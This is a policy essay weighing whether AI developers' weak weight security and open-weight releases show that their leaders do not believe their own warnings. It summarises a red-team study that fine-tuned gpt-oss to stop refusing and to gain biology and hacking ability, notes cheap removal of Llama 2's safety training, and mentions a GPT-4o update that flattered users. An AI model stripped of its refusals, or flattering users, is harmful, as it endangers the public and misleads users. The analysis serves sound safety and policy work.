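It weakens as models become better at AI research. Anthropic found that Alibaba used Claude to help develop internal systems for building models, create training environments and investigate new architectures. Anthropic also expects frontier models to help build their own successors. A laboratory with the weights of such a model could use it for research without the developer being able to monitor it or cut off access. Chinese laboratories also have skilled staff, whom Anthropic describes as world-class.

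A shortage of chips would still hold back a thief. Anthropic argues that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, so a lead in computing power becomes a lead in methods. A thief with few chips might learn how to build a successor to the stolen model but lack the computing power to do it, whereas one with good access to smuggled or foreign chips might keep up. The case for tolerating weak weight security therefore depends on chip controls working. It also weakens as automated research gets closer, the same development that leads executives to call the race urgent. A group that wants a model only for information about pathogens doesn't need a successor, so the theft is dangerous even if the group doesn't know how to build one.

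## Why would a developer that warns of catastrophe publish its weights?

A developer that publishes its weights deliberately gives them to everyone its security team is supposed to keep out. Haste or underestimating spies can explain weak security, but neither explains why a company would let anyone download its model. A release therefore looks like the clearest sign that a developer doesn't fear its own model.

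OpenAI, xAI and Meta have all published weights. Sam Altman and Elon Musk have both warned publicly of catastrophe. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has given fewer such warnings, so the charge of inconsistency is weaker against him.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Altman had said in July that more safety tests were necessary, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to cause harm, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access.

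The company therefore tested how dangerous a hostile user could make the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The imagined attacker has technical expertise, good tools for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers) and at least $1 million to spend on computing power. The attacker can't build such a model from scratch but can continue training one that someone else built. The researchers acted as the attacker, using OpenAI's most effective training methods.

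They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without much loss of general ability. For biology, they let it search the web and trained it on biology questions and on laboratory protocols with errors inserted by o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from contests in which players exploit a flaw to find hidden text, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

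On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on practical laboratory knowledge and scored lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. In four more tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than a DeepSeek model with web access. The hacking training barely helped. Any improvement on the hardest puzzles was within the margin of error, and every model failed completely without hints in simulated networks, which require a model to chain several steps together.

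OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model had not reached High, the level at which the company's safety framework calls for stronger protections. The margin in biology was narrow. OpenAI put o3 below High, but it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product released only three months after o3, as High. The published model, gpt-oss, was close in general ability to o4-mini, a cheaper closed model released alongside o3 in April. OpenAI gave away a model slightly weaker than its April products and kept its best model, GPT-5, for sale, launching it two days after gpt-oss.

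A real attacker might do better than the researchers. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data were limited and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI's model card has a section on recommendations the company did not adopt.

The test is still decent evidence that OpenAI was concerned, because the company delayed a product to look for a result that could have embarrassed it. Outsiders can't know whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

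### xAI's older Groks

Musk's company publishes its models once they are out of date. It released Grok-1 in March 2024, according to People Matters. In August 2025 it published Grok 2.5, which Musk called its best model of the previous year, and he promised Grok 3 in about six months. TechBriefly (2026) reported that in February 2026, when the six months were up, Musk confirmed that Grok 3 would be released. Grok 3 was then a year old. In July the company, now part of SpaceX, began selling Grok 4.5 through its own services, according to CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*.

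xAI had already launched Grok 3 and Grok 4 when it published Grok 2.5's weights, so the published model was two generations behind. It probably hadn't crossed a capability threshold either, because it dates from 2024 and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treated any of its own models as past a biological threshold until 2025. A test of Grok 2.5 itself would be stronger evidence than this comparison with rival models.

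xAI did restrict what people may do with the weights. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the licence forbids using Grok 2 to develop other large models and sets conditions on commercial use. These terms protect xAI from competitors but would not deter a terrorist. They are hard to enforce even against better-known users. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

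If Musk means his warnings, the practice of publishing each model once it is a generation or two old is harder to defend than any single release. A company that does this will sooner or later publish a dangerous model, unless somebody tests each one first and has the power to stop its release.

### Meta's changes of course

In his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that open models should be safer because many people can scrutinise them, and that wide access would let large institutions check the power of small bad actors. He also said that selling access to models was not Meta's business. A year later, he wrote in a memo that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

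Meta then launched its best model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing the weights, though it hoped to open later versions (Quartz, 2026). eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* says the company gave safety concerns as its reason for withholding the weights.

On 10 August, Meta returned to open releases with Muse Glimmer, a family of small models that it distilled from Muse Spark (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) scored the model at 35 on its index of general ability, against 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's best closed model at the time. That 22-point gap is about as large as the gain Meta's open models had made over the previous 16 months, from Llama 4 Maverick's score of 14.

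Two months later the gap was much smaller. On 15 October Meta published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, or weights, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that it is based on Muse Spark 1.2, the August flagship, with extra safety training for use outside Meta's own controls. Meta had meanwhile launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would release that model's weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). It had also launched the stronger Muse Wonder, which stays closed. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said Meta generally keeps its most advanced models closed for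 security and performance reasons.

Outsiders have less evidence about whether Meta's open models have crossed a threshold. The company's 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model at its High level. If that rule still applied, the publication of Muse Spark Open implies that Meta placed it below High. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta published no assessment against the framework when it released Llama 4 in 2025, and the framework didn't commit it to publish one.

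Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights in April over safety and published those of a later version in October. The later version had extra safety training, but users can remove it, so it can't fully explain the change. The release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese open model, in July gave Meta a better reason, since people could already download a comparable model for free. Meta also had commercial reasons. Nolan suggests it wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

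### The claim that thieves will get the weights anyway

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that America's adversaries are great at espionage, that stealing a model that fits on a thumb drive is relatively easy, and that most technology companies are far from making it harder. He argued that keeping models closed would therefore leave a few big companies and hostile states with the best AI, while universities and small businesses went without.

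He was right about the state of security, judging by the ratings of late 2026. He was also right about the size of the files, since the larger gpt-oss model takes up 61 gigabytes and fits on a cheap thumb drive. But a developer controls who can plug a drive into its machines, and RAND's recommendations are largely about controlling that kind of access. If weights are easy to steal from most companies, those companies could also respond by improving their security.

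The argument also treats theft by one state as if it were release to everybody. Suppose a state is 90% likely to steal a closed model, and one theft in 50 ends with the weights reaching extremists. Extremists then have a 1.8% chance of getting the model. If the developer publishes the weights, extremists can certainly get them, which is more than 50 times as likely. These figures are invented, but publication would still be much worse on this measure even if state theft were certain.

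The argument is stronger for someone whose main fear is a hostile state with a monopoly on powerful AI. If the state will get the model anyway, publication at least gives it to everyone else. Zuckerberg seems to hold this view. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes his August 2026 essay, in which he proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety". A leader who thinks concentrated power is the main danger can publish weights without contradicting himself. But if he also believed that a single group with a stolen model could kill millions, he would have to explain how a balance of power would stop that group.

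### Marginal risk

OpenAI's main defence of gpt-oss was that the release would add little to the harm people could already do with other downloadable models. This added harm is called marginal risk. Absolute risk is the harm people could do with the model if no similar model existed. On three of the four biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss. On the fourth, which covers fixing failed laboratory procedures, gpt-oss was clearly better even before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological ability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

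If anything, the comparison was unfair to gpt-oss, because the researchers did not give the rival models the same hostile training and so understated how dangerous those models could become.

Marginal risk is the right measure for judging a single release. If an equally capable model is already free, withholding another one protects nobody, so a leader who sincerely fears catastrophe could publish it. But the measure gives poor guidance for a series of releases. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 points on some scale and the best open model scores 60. If each new release beats the last by five points, the eighth reaches 100, though no release has added more than five. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

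OpenAI's reason for relying on marginal risk is also debatable. It gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases because it can do little about a model once it has published the weights. A company that can't correct a mistake would normally want a larger margin of safety, measured against the harm the model could cause.

Competitors also keep moving the baseline. Özcan and colleagues call it a "moving target" and note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. By October 2026 Meta could compare its model with Kimi K3. In Meta's own results, as relayed by Arab48, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test against Kimi's 85, though it did better at choosing and using tools. American agencies accuse Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and other companies of distilling American models. If the agencies are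 right, abilities copied from closed American models helped raise the baseline that American developers now use to justify their own releases.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models, also started a political fight. Some American officials then reportedly wanted to stop companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter asking policymakers not to restrict open weights. It had 77 signatories when Anthropic replied three days later, according to PPC Land, and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed within days, and the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Meta and SpaceX.

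The signatories grant that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They also argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The signatories include OpenAI and Google, which both sell closed models.

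The best example for the signatories' case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face turned to open models to investigate because the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models mistook its work for an attack and blocked it. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* describes how OpenAI has also published gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss that sorts content according to a safety policy the user writes. But defenders do not always need published weights. A developer could help Hugging Face without helping its attackers by giving vetted security teams a hosted model with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face would then depend on the developer's permission in an emergency, which the signatories want to avoid.

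Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software for running open models, so the letter served their business. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, had the opposite interest. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes the company as the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open models and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He thought banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate companies. He asked for compulsory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He rejected the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with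 widely available materials, while building a defence would take years.

Amodei's objection fits biology better than hacking, where defenders with an equal model can fix flaws quickly. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's worries about hacking credible, but criticised its position because restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. The last point is fair about states but less convincing about small groups, who can't train such a model and would struggle to steal one.

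### No way to take it back

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

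Once the weights are published, the developer can also no longer monitor how people use them, and users can remove the model's refusals. Some misuse of open models is already common. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This harm is grave, but it differs from the catastrophes that AI company leaders describe.

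The most promising protection is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues describe research in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, in one case using less than 1% of the computing power used in training, though that method also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the gpt-oss data and roughly halved some of its biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose data was not reduced in the same way. A company that feared misuse of its open models could filter much more strictly, though this would make them somewhat less useful in medicine and research.

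Some defenders of open releases reply that published models trail the frontier, so the world has time to prepare. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of a 6 to 12 month lag. That delay helps with software flaws but only postpones the danger from biological weapons. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards for a model in May 2025. If open models trail by a year at most, they would have reached similar abilities by about May 2026, without the safeguards that Anthropic thought necessary.

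A model's size doesn't offer much protection either. Meta says Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. A small group would not need a data centre to use it.

### The model released and the models to come

Publishing a model's weights is strong evidence of what the developer thinks of that model. If a company published a model that its own tests had placed above a danger threshold, it would be very hard to believe that its leaders took the threshold seriously. OpenAI tested gpt-oss and judged it below its threshold before publishing it. Grok 2.5 was old enough that Musk could think it harmless. Meta's case is less clear, because it had cited safety when it withheld an earlier version of the same model.

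A leader can expect catastrophe from later models and still publish gpt-oss without contradiction. Wallace and colleagues say that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High capability, and that safe releases would then probably need new methods.

Keeping the best model closed is just as weak as evidence that a company fears its models. A company that thought AI harmless would also keep its strongest model for paying customers and give away a weaker one to attract developers. Fortune (2025) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called gpt-oss "complementary" to the company's other products at launch.

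A developer's release rule is better evidence of how it will treat future models than any single release. OpenAI's rule depends on a test, so it should lead the company to withhold an open model that reaches High after hostile training. xAI's rule depends on a model's age, and Meta's depends on its rank, since Meta generally holds back its most advanced models. Every model ages and loses its rank, so a developer following either rule would eventually release a model that was dangerous when it was new. Meta's August flagship went from closed to open in about two months. A leader who expects catastrophe needs a rule that can keep a model closed permanently, even after the company has a better one to sell.

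## Could weak security reflect infeasibility or cost rather than disbelief?

A company that chooses not to publish its weights may still be unable to protect them from an intelligence service. It may leave them exposed because nobody yet knows how to secure them, because security would slow its research, or because a rival would overtake it while it spent money on protection. Its leaders may also expect dangerous models to arrive only later, fear their own models more than theft, or doubt that better security would stop anyone. Someone who sincerely expects a catastrophe could have any of these reasons. Each would also lead to behavior that outsiders could look for, such as early spending on slow projects.

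### The top level was out of reach in 2024

When RAND published its five security levels in 2024, it judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, the level meant to withstand top-priority state operations, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. The main difficulty was serving customers. A company can keep a research copy of its weights on an isolated network, but a copy used to answer questions over the internet needs some outside connection. RAND thought nobody could defend such a copy against the most capable states with the products then on sale. It suggested that developing and installing the missing measures might take around five years, and it was unsure companies would begin without outside pressure.

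RAND left out of SL5 any measure that needed novel research or might prove impossible, so what remained was mostly engineering. The work it suggested starting soon included cables that physically limit how much data can leave, isolated networks for training and research, and hardware that holds the weights and releases only the model's answers. Banks and internet companies already use similar hardware to guard cryptographic keys. Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misuse. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), he agreed that securing weights needs no new fundamental science and called it one of the most tractable problems in AI safety.

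Infeasibility therefore excuses a company for lacking SL5 but not for failing to start work on it. To confirm this explanation, outsiders would check whether the company is already funding the slow parts, such as developing secure hardware with chip makers, designing data centres that it can isolate later, or asking the government for threat intelligence. RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply, but it says that a company that needs several levels within a few years may have to start the slow measures in parallel. Anthropic's record is mixed, since it postponed its research on isolated networks in May 2026 but had a prototype by October.

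People outside the companies have also started working toward SL5, including Lisa Thiergart's SL5 Task Force. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, with shared support across them. Nevo wants the programme to stop the overwhelming majority of attackers and to let government and industry go on to reach SL5 if that becomes strategically important. The proposal supports the companies' claim that they can't do this alone, since a single developer cannot run a national programme, but it weakens the claim that nothing can be done yet.

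### What SL4 would cost

RAND said that SL4, the security level that should stop states' routine operations, requires significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the lower levels. It said SL4 may also require companies to set up their data centres differently, but never called it impossible.

*Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay Miles Brundage wrote soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, explains why companies resist such compromises. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks delay is a bigger problem than the money spent on security staff and equipment. When fewer employees can reach the weights, fewer can contribute to a project, and when a company compartmentalises its knowledge, fewer people look at each research problem. Employees already grumble about using a company phone, and would like a ban on electronics in the office even less.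 Some traditional measures could destroy the advantage they are supposed to protect. For instance, American companies could not require everyone to have a security clearance, because they depend on many researchers who aren't citizens.

Brianna Rosen, who now directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also told the Financial Times that stronger protection is costly, according to World Journal. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the cost. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the budget of an AI company or division, but warned that his estimate was not well calibrated. For a company that spends $30 billion a year, a third would be $10 billion a year, or ten times what RAND allows for a state's most expensive operation. Yet a leader who counted harm to the public would consider that worth spending if it cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe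 by a tenth of a percentage point. A leader who expects catastrophe but doesn't act because of the cost must therefore also think that the company could not survive the expense, or that the security would hardly reduce the risk.

A measured slowdown would best confirm the cost explanation. Anthropic could help outsiders judge its choices by publishing the productivity losses it measured with its prototype. A company that has never measured the loss is guessing, and managers who dislike a security control may overestimate the loss.

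Good design can also make security less of a hindrance to research. RAND thought better interfaces would significantly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. Most researchers need to query a model or fine-tune it, and software can let them do both without letting them read the weights. Brundage makes the same point and compares such interfaces to single sign-on, which lets an employee use one login for many services. Single sign-on improved security and made work easier.

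### Paying while rivals do not

Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. If a company leads its closest rival by *L* months, security slows its progress by a fraction *f* and the rival's pace stays the same, the lead lasts *L*/*f* months. A four-month lead would last 80 months with a 5% slowdown, 20 months with a 20% slowdown and eight months with a 50% slowdown. Brundage considers a 50% slowdown untenable for any company. He thinks that most single measures would slow a company far less than that, but that imposing them all at once would be very disruptive, so companies tighten security step by step.

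Ladish called this a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone would benefit from restraint but whoever goes first loses out. In February 2024 he thought ordinary incentives might get companies to SL3, and perhaps a few to SL4, but not to SL5. The December 2026 rating of OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 fits his forecast. It also fits the view that the leaders never believed their warnings, because a purely commercial company would stop at about the same level. Brundage points to another weakness in the incentives. If spies rob a company and the public never finds out, users and national security suffer but the company faces no consequences.

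Outsiders can distinguish a company held back by competition from an indifferent one by watching what it does when competition no longer stands in the way. The former should support rules that also bind its rivals, and it should tighten security when it has a comfortable lead. Anthropic argued in its 2026 policy that the strongest protections need collective action, and Amodei has asked for compulsory security standards, as expected of a company held back by competition. If a company blamed competition for its weak security while lobbying against such rules, its explanation would not be credible.

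Anne Neuberger told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more, which contradicts the idea that they have reached the limit of what is feasible. She also called for compelling them to tighten security. That is consistent with the competitive explanation, since companies that would tighten security anyway would not need to be compelled. Neuberger was one of the experts RAND consulted in 2024, so her view and RAND's are not fully independent.

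The government could apply such pressure in several ways. In a separate study, RAND describes three models of compliance: enforced standards for developers of high-risk models, a programme that authorises developers to sell to federal agencies, and an industry consortium that certifies its members. A fourth model leaves companies to regulate themselves while the government contributes standards, intelligence and expertise. Enforced standards would do most to remove the disadvantage of paying for security when competitors don't, because a company could avoid the authorisation programme by giving up federal customers and avoid certification by staying out of the consortium.

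Sharing the cost would also help. If, hypothetically, five developers would each gain $300 million from a secure chip that costs $1 billion to develop, none would pay for it alone, even though their combined gain would be $1.5 billion. Brundage recommends this kind of investment for confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. At the time he wrote, the available versions did not work at the scale of commercial models and had not been tested enough to be trusted against serious attackers. He proposed government and philanthropic research money, tax credits for chip makers, and a promise to consider these features when awarding government contracts.

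Brundage's other priority is free, well-documented software that shows companies how to let employees query and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. Companies have different systems, so they couldn't all install the same code, but they use enough of the same software to learn from worked examples. Brundage compares this to the help that nuclear powers give one another in securing their stockpiles, because almost nobody benefits from loose weapons. But unlike nuclear powers, AI companies compete to sell their technology to the public, so one may hesitate to give a rival a tool that removes the rival's disadvantage.

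### Dangerous models are still to come

A leader may sincerely warn about future models and see little reason to secure today's models. This was a reasonable defence when GPT-4 was the best model. But in his 2024 talk, Ladish said Amodei had recently thought AI might have biological weapons capability in two to three years. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections about 15 months after the talk, as a precaution against that kind of danger, so the forecast was not far off.

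For a model whose main danger is helping terrorists, SL3 may be enough, and a company could hope to reach it in two or three years. The timing is much harder for models that automate AI research, which states would spend heavily to steal. Anthropic thinks such models might arrive as soon as early 2027. Under RAND's five-year estimate for SL5, work would have had to start in early 2022, before RAND had published anything about weight security. A company that believed its models were dangerous and accepted both estimates should have concluded that the work was already late. It might then have hurried, slowed model development, or decided that SL5 could not be reached in time and spent the money elsewhere.

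If developers planned and spent on security before their models became dangerous, that would confirm that timing explains weak security. Anthropic did expand early. According to Ladish, its security team grew from two part-time people in 2022, himself included, to a few dozen by early 2024, with plans to double again soon. But its larger security drive in 2026 came only after Mythos had become attractive to thieves. By late 2026, after Mythos and Astra, the leader of an AI company could no longer easily say that dangerous models were far away.

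### Fear of the model more than the thief

Some leaders worry mostly about losing control of their own systems. On the day the Financial Times published the ratings, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned against letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, Daily Sabah reports. Someone with that fear might spend the next million dollars on studying models' behaviour rather than on stopping spies.

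Ladish replied that theft would ruin the plans for keeping AI under control, most of which rely on a cautious developer. In its superalignment project, for example, OpenAI intended to use AI systems of about human ability to do safety research, but the same systems could also do research that makes AI more powerful. Ladish doubted that a rival desperate enough to steal such a system would follow the original developer's precautions. The thief could also remove the model's safety training, as Ladish's group did with Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

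His argument is strong when the thief has enough chips to develop the stolen model further, and weaker when a small group only wants to run it. Even a leader who rejected his argument would want much of the same security to stop a model from copying itself out. So the fear of misaligned AI can explain why a company neglects background checks or protection against bribery, but not why it neglects isolated networks. A company that really feared misalignment more than theft would spend heavily on containing its models and rank theft lower in its internal risk assessments. OpenAI's containment controls after the Hugging Face attack fit this pattern, although the attack had just made containment the more urgent problem.

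### Doubt that security works

Brundage uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks that nobody can protect AI systems from capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He finds the view reasonable but rejects it. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and he notes that the Stuxnet operation, in which the United States and Israel sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reportedly cost about a billion dollars.

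Even governments often fail to keep out spies. Ladish describes how China stole many of the designs for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors and working inwards from there, although the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property. AI companies also depend on many suppliers. In another case, Chinese hackers took 22 million records from the federal personnel office, although the government had good reason to protect them because they included the details that people disclose to get security clearances.

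Ladish thinks that even advanced states must choose their targets, because previously unknown software flaws are expensive to find and using one risks revealing it. Better security then protects a company by sending some attackers elsewhere, even if it cannot stop the most determined. As examples of successful security, Brundage notes that no terrorist group has exploded a nuclear weapon in an American city, and that the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites routinely protect cryptographic keys whose theft could be worth billions of dollars. He wants to protect weights in the same way, by keeping them in something like a vault that lets only approved kinds of request and answer pass through, so that stealing them would cost more than building an equivalent model.

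Brundage limits his proposed vault to weights because he expects protecting a large share of research secrets to be too expensive. Nobody has built the vault yet, though, and commercial AI models handle far more requests than a cryptographic key does.

If leaders doubted that security could stop states, we would expect them to prepare for theft. They might pay for vaccines, help software companies fix the flaws that a stolen model could exploit, or agree with the government on what to do after a theft. A company that did none of this would seem indifferent to the danger rather than resigned to theft. Doubting that security can stop states also doesn't excuse weak security against ordinary criminals. Ladish cites Lapsus$, a group he describes as not far from a bunch of teenagers, which stole source code and the login details of 71,000 employees from the chip maker Nvidia by deceiving people,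 without advanced hacking tools.

### Would better security intensify the race?

A leader might even think that strong security would be harmful. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues this by comparing two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, no company would profit from training one, so few would invest. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build a very powerful AI could dominate everyone else, so everyone would have a strong reason to race. Second place would also be worse, because rivals could no longer catch up by stealing. Each improvement in security moves the world a little towards the second extreme.

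Suppose a project costs $50 billion and earns $100 billion if nobody steals the result, but nothing if somebody does. If the chance of theft is 60%, the expected income is $40 billion and an investor doesn't invest. If better security cuts that chance to 30%, the expected income is $70 billion and the investor does.

The post also contains the best evidence against this argument. According to the post, states could almost certainly steal models from the leading labs, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion to build artificial general intelligence. Investors evidently did not expect theft to wipe out their returns. They may have been right, because an intelligence service that steals a model would probably keep it secret and would not take the developer's customers. If theft costs investors little, preventing it would make them only slightly more willing to invest.

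Theft might also speed up the race, if Anthropic is right that close competition puts companies under more pressure. Which effect is larger depends on whether developers hurry because winning is worth a lot or because a rival is close behind, and neither *Hot Take* nor Anthropic has measured this.

The writer deliberately left out misuse and accepted that the case for better security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about it. They also suggested that companies in an obviously insecure world might decline to create dangerous abilities, knowing that someone would misuse them. Anthropic's conduct since then counts against this, because it has kept building more capable models despite admitting that its security is weak against states. A government or charity could coherently withhold security funding to slow the race, but a developer raising tens of billions of dollars to win it would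 struggle to give this as its reason for weak security.

### The eight measures that were feasible

The explanations above are strongest for SL4 and SL5. But in 2024 RAND listed eight urgent priorities and thought companies could complete most of them within about a year if they tried. None of the eight was fully in place across the leading developers at the time. RAND considered confidential computing harder than the others but included it because the industry strongly agreed on its value.

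The table sets the list against what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed.

| RAND's priority in 2024 | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A security plan that covers all the ways to steal weights | Anthropic plans for six categories of attack, with no separate category for bribed or planted staff |
| All copies on a few controlled, monitored systems | Anthropic blocks copying to storage outside its perimeter; OpenAI said in 2023 that only it and Microsoft held its unreleased weights |
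| Fewer people with access | Anthropic cut standing access in 2026 but gave no numbers |
| Interfaces that resist copying | Anthropic limits outgoing data and allows only approved software; its list of controls does not describe a copy-resistant interface |
| A programme against insider threats | OpenAI reported investment in 2023 and later vetted staff more closely; Anthropic requires a second person to approve access but does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders |
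| Several independent layers of defence | OpenAI claims several layers but not how many are independent; Anthropic lists ten controls |
| Outside experts who imitate real thieves | A METR researcher attacked Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, which is a different test |
| Confidential computing | Not among Anthropic's ten controls |

The clearest progress is on access, where Anthropic's changes closely match what RAND asked for. OpenAI's statement about Microsoft comes from a 2023 blog post quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The statement identifies which companies held the weights, but not how many machines or people within them did.

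The evidence is weakest for outside testing and confidential computing. The lack of evidence about testing matters more, because a company can hire a team to attempt a theft without waiting for new technology. For SL3, RAND recommends testing by an elite external team that has substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, and that also tests what a disloyal employee could do. The reviews that the Financial Times described may have included such testing, but the published accounts do not describe how the reviewers worked.

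A company may have taken a security measure without disclosing it, since security teams have good reasons to hide details. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic says it has invested significantly in protecting its weights. The overall ratings are harder to attribute to secrecy. RAND's one-year timeframe had passed by mid-2025, and about 18 months later both companies were still at or just below SL3, where most of the eight measures belong. In early 2024, Ladish had guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3.

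The companies can partly defend themselves by pointing out that what they had to secure kept growing, as they added staff, cloud providers and data centres throughout this period. They can also point out that RAND's estimate of a year assumed they would give the work priority. But this means they gave other work more priority, and that choice still needs explaining.

### How much should a missing measure change anyone's mind?

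Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that the leaders of 100 companies all warn of catastrophe and half of the leaders mean it. An observer who knows nothing else about a company should then be 50% confident that its leader is sincere.

SL4 is so difficult that nearly every company misses it. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have sincere leaders, and the probability of missing SL4 is 0.90 for those companies and 0.98 for the rest. Then 45 companies with sincere leaders and 49 with insincere leaders lack SL4. Learning that a company lacks SL4 therefore lowers an observer's confidence that its leader is sincere only from 50% to about 48% (45 of 94).

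Some security measures are cheap and feasible, such as paying an outside team to try to steal the weights. If a sincere leader has a 30% chance of skipping such a measure and an insincere leader has a 70% chance, then among 50 leaders of each kind, 15 sincere and 35 insincere ones would skip it. An observer who learns that a company has skipped it should be only 30% confident that its leader is sincere, because 15 of the 50 companies that skip it have a sincere leader.

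The calculation depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. In Bayes' rule, the odds of sincerity after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(missing the measure | sincere) ÷ P(missing the measure | insincere).

For SL4 the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.92, which barely changes the odds. For the cheap measure it is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. If a measure is impossible, everyone lacks it, so both probabilities are 1 and the observer learns nothing. SL5 was impossible in 2024, so lacking it then was no evidence of disbelief.

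Neglecting a security measure is evidence of disbelief only if a leader who believed the models were dangerous would probably have taken it. Difficulty, cost and competition all make such a leader more likely to skip a measure, so its absence is weaker evidence. Measures that pay for themselves, such as hardware login keys, also reveal little, because a leader who saw no danger would have reason to adopt them too. The most informative measures are affordable, do a lot to prevent a catastrophic theft and do little for profits. Tests by outside experts who imitate terrorists or disloyal staff come close to this, as do tight limits on who can read the full weights.

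Several omissions are weaker evidence of disbelief when they share a cause. If a company skipped two cheap measures for unrelated reasons, the same figures would lower an observer's confidence that it believes its models are dangerous from 50% to about 16%. But one overworked security team could easily cause both omissions, and the second would then add little evidence.

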